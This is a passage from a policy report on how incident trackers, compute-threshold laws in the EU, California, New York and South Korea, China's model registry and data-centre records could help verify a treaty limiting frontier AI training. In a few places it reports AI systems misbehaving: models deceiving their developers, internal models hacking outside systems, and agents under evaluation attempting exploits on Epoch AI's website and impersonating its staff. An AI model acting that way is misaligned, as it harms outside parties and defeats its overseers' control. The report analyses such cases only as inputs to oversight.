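| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | national market surveillance authorities | no |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | similar harms, plus serious security breaches such as theft of a model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a security breach | the EU's AI Office | no |
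| California, SB 53 | catastrophic harm; death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | the state's Office of Emergency Services | anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | state authorities | no |
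| China, cybersecurity incident measures | attacks, failures and leaks above a set severity, such as the loss of a million people's personal data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, also the police and the sector's regulator | no |

China's measures took effect in November 2025 and California's law in January 2026. The EU has moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. This delay matters little for a treaty on frontier development, because the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The AI Act only requires developers of these models to report incidents without undue delay. The specific deadlines are in the voluntary code of practice.

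Regulators should learn far more from these reports than they can from a tracker. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the third draft of the EU code, which committed companies to reconstructing the chain of events and analysing the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm. Such a report would show which model was involved, which news stories often omit.

Other governments would not see a report that revealed a breach. In the EU, incident reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found that none has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them. California's first summary of incident reports is not due until 2027 and will not name companies.

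The triggers are also narrower than they sound. As California's law is worded, a developer would not have to report a hack by an internal model, like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, if nobody was hurt, the damage was less than catastrophic and the model had not dangerously deceived its developer. But unlike trackers, the law covers models the public has never used, so a developer that caught an unreleased model deceiving it might have to tell the state even if no journalist had heard of the model.

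But a developer that had hidden a forbidden training run from inspectors would hardly describe the resulting model to an emergency services office.

Even where governments are willing to combine their incident reports, doing so is hard because each law defines an incident differently. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, the framework is meant to make reports from different countries comparable. It lists 29 items that a report can cover, such as the basic facts of the event, the severity of the harm and details of the AI system. Seven are mandatory. AIM already fills in some of the same fields from news stories, and the OECD is developing a form that would let anyone submit an incident. McGregor, whose database helped shape the framework, credits it with starting work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and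 ISO.

The framework doesn't require anyone to report. Governments could in principle add questions about how a model was developed, but companies would still be the ones answering them. McGregor thinks governments should begin with security incidents, where they have decades of experience in sharing data and companies have less to fear from lawsuits. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and set out steps towards federal reporting. Security incidents are also the most relevant to a treaty, since a stolen model could end up with a party that never declared a training run.

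### A breach need not harm anyone

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and a developer completes one in secret. The breach is complete once the run crosses the threshold. Nobody has used the model yet, so it has harmed nobody, and the case fails the first of Mengesha and colleagues' filters. Any harm that follows may come months later. A better-funded tracker with editors in Beijing would have the same problem.

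AIM's hazards are a partial exception, because they require no actual harm. On 2 December 2026 the OECD's AIM listed a report that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, were getting around US export controls by linking large numbers of Nvidia desktop graphics cards to train AI models. AIM's software detected no harm in the story and labelled it a hazard. The report is far more useful than reports of deepfake scams to someone verifying a limit on compute, because an inventory that counted only data-centre chips would miss those cards. AIID would probably exclude it, since its definition calls for an alleged harm or near harm. But AIM added only the label, and a verifier who followed the news would have seen the story anyway, without having to pick it out from items like Musk's warning.

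Even when harm occurs, the public record may not identify the model. In late October 2026, AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Trajectory Labs, which tests the safety of AI models, was running the agents in an evaluation. Epoch had not approved the first of the three events or been warned about it. It later published an account on its website, and the AI Incident Database had listed the case as Incident 1828 by 15 November.

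The other trackers depend on someone else to notice the case. AIM draws on news outlets, so a journalist would have to pick up Epoch's account. AIAAIC needs a submission, and MIT's tracker can classify the case only after its researchers next import AIID's reports. None of these trackers could identify the models from Epoch's report. Trajectory said the agents were publicly available frontier models, but Epoch had not verified which ones and declined to name any. An investigator facing a hostile government would have far less information than was available here, where the victim was a group that studies AI and the operator was willing to talk.

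Incidents have nonetheless revealed internal systems. AIID's Incident 1471 concerns an AI agent used inside Meta, whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who were not supposed to see it. The event took place in March 2026 and was added to the database in May or later. The hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July are a better example, because the disclosures revealed that unreleased models existed and some of what those models could do. If either model had come from an undeclared training run, the disclosure would have been the first public sign of it. However, all three companies are American, and a large press watches them closely.

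An incident alone falls far short of proving a breach. If a power company suffered an attack more sophisticated than any known model could manage, investigators would have to establish that AI carried it out, then rule out a declared model, a modified open model and a stolen copy. They would then have to trace the undeclared model to a particular developer. Even then, they would know little about how much compute was used to train it, because distillation or a better training method can produce a strong model below the threshold.

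An unexplained incident could still be a useful tip. Under the arrangement Daley describes, the joint secretariat could reasonably ask for access to a site after an attack that no declared model could explain. But such tips would arise only if a cheating developer used its model on other people. The developer could instead keep the model on its own network and use it to design the next one. Advocates of pacing worry most about this use, and it is the least likely to appear in an incident report.

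## What must developers report to governments about training compute?

A reporting duty tied to training compute could cover even a model that never leaves its developer's network, because it depends on how much computation was used to train the model, not on whether the model has hurt anyone. The European Union, California and South Korea have laws in force that use a compute threshold, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

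Only the EU clearly requires developers above a compute threshold to tell a regulator how many FLOP they used. American and Korean laws use compute thresholds to determine which developers must take safety measures and describe them in writing.

### Europe asks for a number

Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to report falls on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the developer that puts it on the European market. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will. Lawmakers amended the Act this year but kept this duty (European Commission, *Article 52*, text of 27 July 2026).

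According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notice has to give the amount of compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider estimated it. The Commission expects providers to make the estimate before they start pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. Providers have to set aside chips in advance, so they should already know roughly how much compute they will use. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must monitor its compute use and notify the Commission if the total exceeds it.

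This requirement comes close to the advance declaration of training runs in Daley's reference case, but a provider that decided on a run at short notice could finish it before the two-week notification deadline. A site with 300,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a day.

Providers must also keep technical documentation, even for much smaller models, because the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) requires this documentation to include training compute, training time and energy consumption. An inspector could compare these figures with each other and with a data centre's electricity records. However, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the documentation only if it asks, and most open-source models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt.

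A provider may argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models) despite its compute. The extra safety duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies this way, but Article 52 does not require the list to include compute figures.

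### Elsewhere the threshold decides who writes safety documents

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A framework describes how a company assesses and handles catastrophic risks, and a transparency report accompanies each new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that this total includes the revenue of affiliates, potentially including major investors. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may also become dangerous and need further legislation.

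A company does not have to state in either document how much compute a model used. A published framework does suggest that the company has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP, but it does not show how many such models the company has trained.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a test that combined 10^26 operations with compute costs above $100 million. The final version adopts California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

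New York requires one filing that California does not. Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must send the Department of Financial Services a disclosure statement. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately held, its owners. The department will therefore know who is building frontier models, but not how large the models are. A new office within the department can write further rules, so it may ask for more later.

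South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that specified who must submit the results of these safety measures.

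The Korean duty has probably produced very little data so far. It applies only to models that meet other criteria besides compute, including being state of the art, according to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. When the law took effect, the government believed no existing model qualified, according to a press report in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* also promised companies at least a year without fines.

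| Law | Threshold | What the public sees | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | a list of models with systemic risk; a summary of each model's training data | estimated FLOP and the method behind it; further documents on request |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | safety framework; transparency report for each released model | summaries of risks from models used internally |
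| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | the same two documents | the company's identity, contacts and owners |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP plus other criteria | labels on AI-generated content | results of safety measures |

### How to estimate a training run

The Commission accepts two methods. A provider can work from its chips and how long they ran, or from the design of the model. For the second method, the standard formula is

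C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a word or part of a word. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about 4 more.

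In 2024 Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total Meta published.

The formula works only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate uses the 37 billion and gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. An outsider who knew only the total parameter count would get 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

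D is also easy to misread. It is the number of tokens a model processes, including repeats. One model in the Commission's annex went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset instead would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

The chip-based method also has problems. For another model in the annex, with about 1 billion parameters, the Commission estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP from 370,000 hours of H100 use, assuming that the chips achieved half their peak speed. The model would have had to train on about 108 trillion tokens for the other formula to give the same total, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. Perhaps the chips ran far below half speed, or some of the hours went on other work. Either way, a verifier who compares a declaration with chip records should expect large discrepancies even from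 honest companies.

### How the choice of what to count can move a model across the line

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, meaning that another copy of the model wrote them. The developer generated 10 trillion such tokens and discarded 9 trillion.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The model generates 3 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best third. Generating text takes only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because it doesn't update the model's parameters.

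| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 14 × 10^12 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Learning from the best attempts | 6 × 10^11 × 1 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing all the attempts | 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Writing all the synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × 10 × 10^12 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 11.6 × 10^24 |

The model crosses the EU's threshold only in the last row. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer has to count the compute used to generate all its private synthetic data, including data it discarded. If it counted only the trillion tokens it kept, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 and it would not have to give notice. It could legitimately stay below the threshold by publishing the synthetic data, because the Commission does not count compute used to generate text that anyone can obtain.

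The Commission also accepts a 30 percent margin of error in the estimate, so a developer that honestly estimated 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 12.5 × 10^24. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, which suggests more precision than the Commission requires.

Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because developers now devote much more compute to it than they did when legislators chose these thresholds. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's definition explicitly includes reinforcement learning, along with fine-tuning and other material changes. The Commission's annex on what to count doesn't mention it by name, but the general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. That seems to cover both generating the model's attempts at a task and training the model on them.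 However, the Commission excludes the training of separate reward models, which some developers use to score the attempts.

Distillation leaves a wider gap, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model. A developer could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a parent that it never sells, then use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distil it into a product that stays below the threshold. The compute used to generate private training text with the parent does count, and it can be substantial. If the parent used a trillion parameters for each token, generating 5 trillion tokens would take 10^25 FLOP by itself. But a developer that buys the text from a competitor may not know how large the competitor's model is, and so can't calculate how much compute was used to generate it.

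Compute used to modify another developer's model can also go unreported. A company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a second company could add 7 × 10^24 FLOP without having to notify anyone.

The Commission may also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities or impact, which partly makes up for these gaps, but only if it knows the model exists. A treaty that limited compute would need to settle all these questions in its text, because otherwise two governments could both report honestly and still accuse each other of cheating.

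### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When unreleased AI models enter the law's field of view"), calls this a structural loophole. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, were in internal testing at the time, so it is debatable whether the Act's duties on documentation, testing and incident reporting applied to them.

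The gap is somewhat narrower than Zhang suggests. The Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of pre-training, so a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has duties before the launch. Its guidelines also treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model to run its customer service would probably be covered. Lawyers could argue either way about a model used only to design the company's next one. A developer that sells nothing in Europe has no duties to the Commission.

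California covers more of the period before release, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. According to Zhang, an Illinois act also expressly lists development as a trigger, although the main disclosure duties in these state laws still depend on deployment. A California developer that trained a model but never deployed it would not have to publish a transparency report.

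### Who checks the figures

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine providers for giving false information in reply to a request. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit using these powers had 36 people.

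Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. According to Zhang, more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission did not publish the full list.

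The AI Office has asked questions, but its requests are not evidence that anyone has checked the answers. To check a FLOP figure, the Office would need chip records, training logs or power data, and would need to know that they were complete. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, treats verifying both declared and undeclared training runs as an unsolved challenge.

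Employees may be a better source. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer could report that a company had left a large reinforcement learning run out of its estimate, an omission that satellites could not detect.

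California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not assign anyone to measure compute. A company that wrongly decided its training compute was below 10^26 FLOP would not have published a framework, so there would be no document to check.

The public can't check much either, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. In December 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics compile to grade developers' openness, listed training compute among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The new laws have not required developers to publish it, and an EU provider can comply fully even if the public learns only that its model is on a list.

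### What regulators may pass on

The Commission must keep the information it collects confidential. However, Article 78(5), reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if they have agreed on confidentiality arrangements. In principle, then, a Chinese or American regulator could see a compute notice. The provision does not mention international organisations, so a treaty secretariat would probably need its own legal basis.

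California's law lets the state pass incident reports to its legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. The US Constitution also forbids states from making treaties, so anything California or New York learned would have to go through the federal government to reach another country.

There is no international body to receive such reports yet. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the EU has backed a proposal for one to monitor AI safety, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries. The EU says it will keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026).

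### Duties to a regulator, not to another state

The EU's notice largely meets the requirement for a legal mandate, because a named party must supply a specific number by a deadline and the Commission can punish it for failing to. The independent datasets and voluntary incident trackers have nothing similar. California, New York and South Korea also have mandates, but the documents they require contain little information about compute.

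Companies owe all of these duties to their regulators. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the Soviet Union owed its list of missiles to the United States, which could object if the list was wrong. If a company fails to notify the Commission of a training run, the United States and China have no right to object or even to find out, and the Commission would break no promise to them if it decided not to pursue the company.

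The European Commission can also change what it collects without other countries' consent. It has the power to adjust the 10^25 threshold, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* states that the threshold is under review. Raising the threshold could make sense for European companies, since many models now exceed it, but could also exclude from reporting training runs that a treaty partner wanted to know about.

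These laws also do not cover training by governments. A public authority counts as a provider under the AI Act only if it puts a model on the market. A defence ministry that trained a model above 10^25 FLOP for its own use would not have to notify the Commission, although this is one of the training runs a rival government would most want declared.

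## What do government registries of AI systems and data centres record?

China's main rules on generative AI require companies to register the services they offer to the public, with no compute threshold. The registry covers many developers that Western researchers know little about. The European Union is preparing a database of AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, and several governments collect figures on data centres. Governments set up these registries to oversee products or electricity use, but an agreement would need records of training runs, chips and unreleased models.

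### How a Chinese company files a model

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, opened an algorithm registry in 2022 for software that recommends content and extended it in 2023 to software that generates content. Later in 2023, it added a much stricter filing requirement for generative AI services. Chinese lawyers call the result a "dual registration system", according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise that draws on interviews with lawyers in 2024. Apps that use someone else's filed model without changing it go through a lighter procedure, which the CAC calls registration.

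| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | public services that recommend or generate content | public services with their own model, or a modified version of another | public services that call a filed model unchanged |
| Main documents | self-assessment; short public description of how the algorithm works | security assessment, blocked keywords, test questions, test accounts | similar, but no security assessment |
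| Government tests of the model | usually none | provincial, then national | provincial |

In all three cases, the duty applies only to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to include most chatbots.

Two guides for companies describe the generative AI filing: the Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* ("Guide to algorithm filing, model filing and registration") and *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026) ("Compliance guide to filing generative AI services"), which a Beijing legal society supported. The steps vary a little between provinces, but the usual order is:

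1. The company contacts the cyberspace office in its province and obtains the form. In Beijing, officials test the model in person before they hand it over.
2. The company fills in the form, assesses the model's security and sets up test accounts for officials.
3. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company adjusts it and tries again.
4. The CAC has experts repeat the review, consults other bodies including the police and the industry ministry, and issues a filing number.

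The security assessment is mostly about what the model might write. The company has to show that it obtained its training data legally, and that the model refuses forbidden questions without refusing too many harmless ones. It also submits a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. Guangdong province asks for keywords covering 17 kinds of risk, test questions covering 31, and 20 test accounts, ten of them without the company's content filters. Those ten accounts would make it much easier for an arms control inspector to find out what a model can do.

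Scholars disagree about whether China's filing requirement for AI models amounts to a licence. The regulation describes a filing, but Bit Wise found that officials get access to a model before launch and can keep it offline until they are satisfied. That gives the Cyberspace Administration of China more control over a release than the European Commission gets from a notice that a model has reached a compute threshold.

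However, the form does not seem to ask for training compute. According to the compliance guide, a company reports the sources and size of its training data and the computing resources it will use to run the service. Companies in Beijing also describe the model's architecture. If they include the number of parameters and the number of passes through the data, officials could estimate training compute with the 6 × P × D formula. They probably could not check the estimate against the software. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) examined the user manual for the older algorithm registry and found that companies had to list their datasets but apparently did not have to hand over their code.

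### What DeepSeek's entry shows

The public sees very little of this. The CAC's list gives each model's name, the organisation that filed it, its territory and its registration number, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024). CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) reported that DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind the R1 model, was on the list by spring 2025.

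A foreign verifier could confirm from DeepSeek's entry that officials have tested one of the company's models and approved it for public use. The entry also names the legal entity responsible, which the verifier could look up in company records, patents and procurement notices. The territory, Zhejiang province, indicates which provincial office handled the filing and so probably holds the documents. Inspectors would then know whom to ask for those documents if a treaty ever gave them the right to see them.

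A verifier could not tell which model DeepSeek's registry entry refers to. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from the registries and found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 shared a single entry, as did the many versions of Alibaba's Qwen and those of Moonshot's Kimi. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If it trained a successor with a hundred times as much, the public list might not change.

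The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of models. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice in the algorithm registry, once for its consumer products and once for its business customers. Local governments pay companies to file, which probably adds entries too. According to Qian, Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Qian warns against treating the totals as a measure of innovation.

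Those totals have risen quickly. The CAC had approved 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, along with 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice covering approvals from September and October.

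The CAC published that notice on 20 November, so a service approved on 1 September could have waited 80 days to appear in it. Provincial offices often announce approvals sooner. The longer delay comes before approval. A company can file only once it has a finished model, and the review then usually takes two to five months, so the record appears far too late for a treaty meant to stop a training run.

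### The strengths of China's registry

Filing is compulsory, and the CAC enforces it. Officials can issue warnings, order changes and suspend a service. In 2025 the authorities in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps that had not filed and gave them a deadline to do so, according to the compliance guide. Shanghai authorities opened cases against three websites that had put their AI features back online without approval. App stores must also check that a service complies before they list it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reported that the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke various rules in the first phase of a 2026 campaign.

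So many violations suggest that small operators often ignore the rules. A large developer would find the rules harder to ignore, since it needs app stores, advertising and millions of users. The registry is probably close to complete for well-known public products.

The registry also covers organisations that rarely appear in English-language news. Qian found seven models from the state-linked computing group Inspur, five from China Telecom, three from China Mobile, and a civil engineering model from Tongji University. DeepSeek had surprised outsiders, and Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* recommends the filings to them because the registry could help them notice the next such company. A verifier could use the registry, which has no equivalent among incident trackers, as a checklist of Chinese organisations able to build or adapt a model, then look for evidence of how much compute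 each has.

However, companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China do not have to file, because they are exempt under Article 2 of the regulation, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) ("Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services"). Qian lists internal company systems, military research and overseas operations among the registry's omissions. A company could comply with the regulation without filing even if it trained the largest model in the country, as long as it used that model only to design the next one.

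An old count gives some idea of how many models are not on the list. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr found 305 models in China, and about 45 percent of them had completed the filing, according to Bit Wise. Some of the others may have been still under review, since the CAC publishes only successful filings. Also, 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned a public launch.

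### Subsidy claims may say more about compute

The offices that hand out subsidies may have better records of Chinese training compute. Shanghai offers "compute vouchers" to organisations that rent AI computing power to develop or use models. They can claim directly, or the company that rents out the chips can claim through a city platform for allocating computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's call for applications, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). A claim for rented chips should come with contracts or invoices, which would show who used how much computing power and when. The CAC does not appear to ask for any of this on its form.

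Other cities have similar schemes. Qingdao has offered to pay up to 20 percent of the computing costs of filed models, including general-purpose models with at least 100 billion parameters, capped at 5 million yuan. A developer reaches the cap after spending 25 million yuan, or about $3.6 million. That amount would buy roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, so the subsidy gives a company no reason to document a larger run in full.

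Applying for a subsidy is voluntary, and Shanghai's vouchers exclude chips rented from an affiliated company. The big technology groups own much of their hardware, so their largest training runs would not appear in subsidy claims. If China agreed to share the claims, they could still help a verifier check the records of companies that rent chips.

### Europe's database of high-risk systems is not ready

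The EU's AI Act creates a registry of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 49 requires providers to register these systems before putting them on the market, and Article 71 requires the European Commission to set up the database. An entry will give the provider's name, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. The public will be able to read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section.

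In June 2026 the EU adopted changes to the Act that postponed its high-risk rules. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Commission does not expect to open the database until the second half of 2027.

A report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026) pointed out that the package did not postpone the separate article containing the duty to register. On one reading, companies have therefore had to register since August 2026, even though the database does not exist yet.

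Even a complete database would be of little use for checking a compute limit, because its entries do not have to include training compute. A two-person company selling a tool to rank CVs will have to register it, but a developer with 100,000 chips will not have to register an unreleased model unless it puts the model into a high-risk product.

### Registers of data centres

Energy officials collect data that are closer to what a verifier needs, because data centres must be built before large models can be trained in them. The EU has the most detailed system. Rules adopted in 2024 require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year to a European database. They report each site's location, owner, installed power, floor area, and electricity and water use.

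Five hundred kilowatts can power about 500 H100-equivalents, far fewer than the roughly 10,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find. A cluster of 500 would take about two months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's database should include almost any European site that could matter under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP or more.

The EU's database of data centres covers fewer sites than it should, because many operators failed to report in the first round. The rules also exempt data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. Operators do not have to say how many AI chips they have, so a bank's servers and a training cluster can look alike. The public gets only totals for each country and for the EU, while the figures for individual sites stay confidential. Reports for each calendar year are due the following May. If a company finished a training run in January 2026,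 the electricity it used would appear in a report due in May 2027, mixed in with everything else the site did that year.

The United States has no federal register of data centres. Its Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes detailed electricity statistics, but utilities report their sales by broad customer class, and data centres mostly fall into the same class as offices and shops. The EIA tried to survey data centres as part of a 2018 study of commercial buildings but got few replies. It has since begun piloting surveys that cover only data centres.

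Companies can also resist compulsory surveys. In early 2024 the EIA used emergency powers to order cryptocurrency miners, whose sites resemble AI data centres, to report their electricity use. A mining company and a Texas trade group sued. Within weeks the agency withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The EIA could still have collected the data through its normal procedure, but that requires public consultation first and takes months.

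China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", meaning capacity suited to AI, which it put at 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second, so this equals roughly 790,000 H100-equivalents if the ministry counts operations the same way chip makers do. The ministry does not list the sites behind the figure, which makes it hard to check against outside estimates of China's compute. A secret cluster of 30,000 H100-equivalents, large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, would add less than 4 percent to the total, too little for anyone to detect by watching the total grow.

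Some Chinese cities monitor individual sites more closely. Computing providers that want to be on Shanghai's recommended list must connect their local AI data centres to the city's energy-efficiency monitoring platform, according to the city's call for applicants, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2025年度“模塑申城”工程服务商推荐目录申报工作的通知* (2025). If the platform records daily power use, it would be far more useful than Europe's yearly reports for catching a short training run. But it covers one city, and only providers that want to be on the list have to connect.

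### The records an agreement would need

| An agreement would need | Closest official record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| training runs above a threshold | China's generative AI filings | compute, dates, and runs that never led to a public service |
| unreleased models | none of these registries | everything, apart from the few that the EU's compute notices cover |
| AI chips at each site | the EU's energy database | number and type of chips; military sites |
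| total AI chips in a country | China's national total | the sites and owners behind it |
| who used the chips, and when | Shanghai's compute vouchers | companies that use their own chips or do not apply |

These records come from different organisations, so they would be more useful if compared. Suppose a company in Shanghai had filed one small chatbot, claimed vouchers for a few hundred chips, and owned a building that drew 50 megawatts all year. It might be renting the space to others, running a popular service for a customer, or training a model it had not disclosed. An official with access to all three sets of records could notice the discrepancy and ask the company to explain it.

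A foreign government could do much less because it has no right to see the filing forms, the voucher claims or the power readings. It can read the public list of filings and the national total. The EU's reporting rules also don't give the United States or China a right to see energy data for individual sites.

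## What can outside researchers measure for themselves?

Researchers can estimate some of these figures without access to anyone's files. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the power and computing capacity of large data centres, which anyone can download, including a government that doubts what an operator has told its regulator. In early December 2026, its *AI Data Centers* covered 99 sites, mostly in the United States. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has about as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100s.

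### Finding a data centre

Epoch usually hears of a new site from a news report, a company announcement, a commercial database or a social media post. It first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. Knowing the county, its researchers searched satellite images for a large area of freshly cleared land and found buildings there that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. A search for one site can also reveal others, as when the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park.

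From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch looks for a combination of three features:

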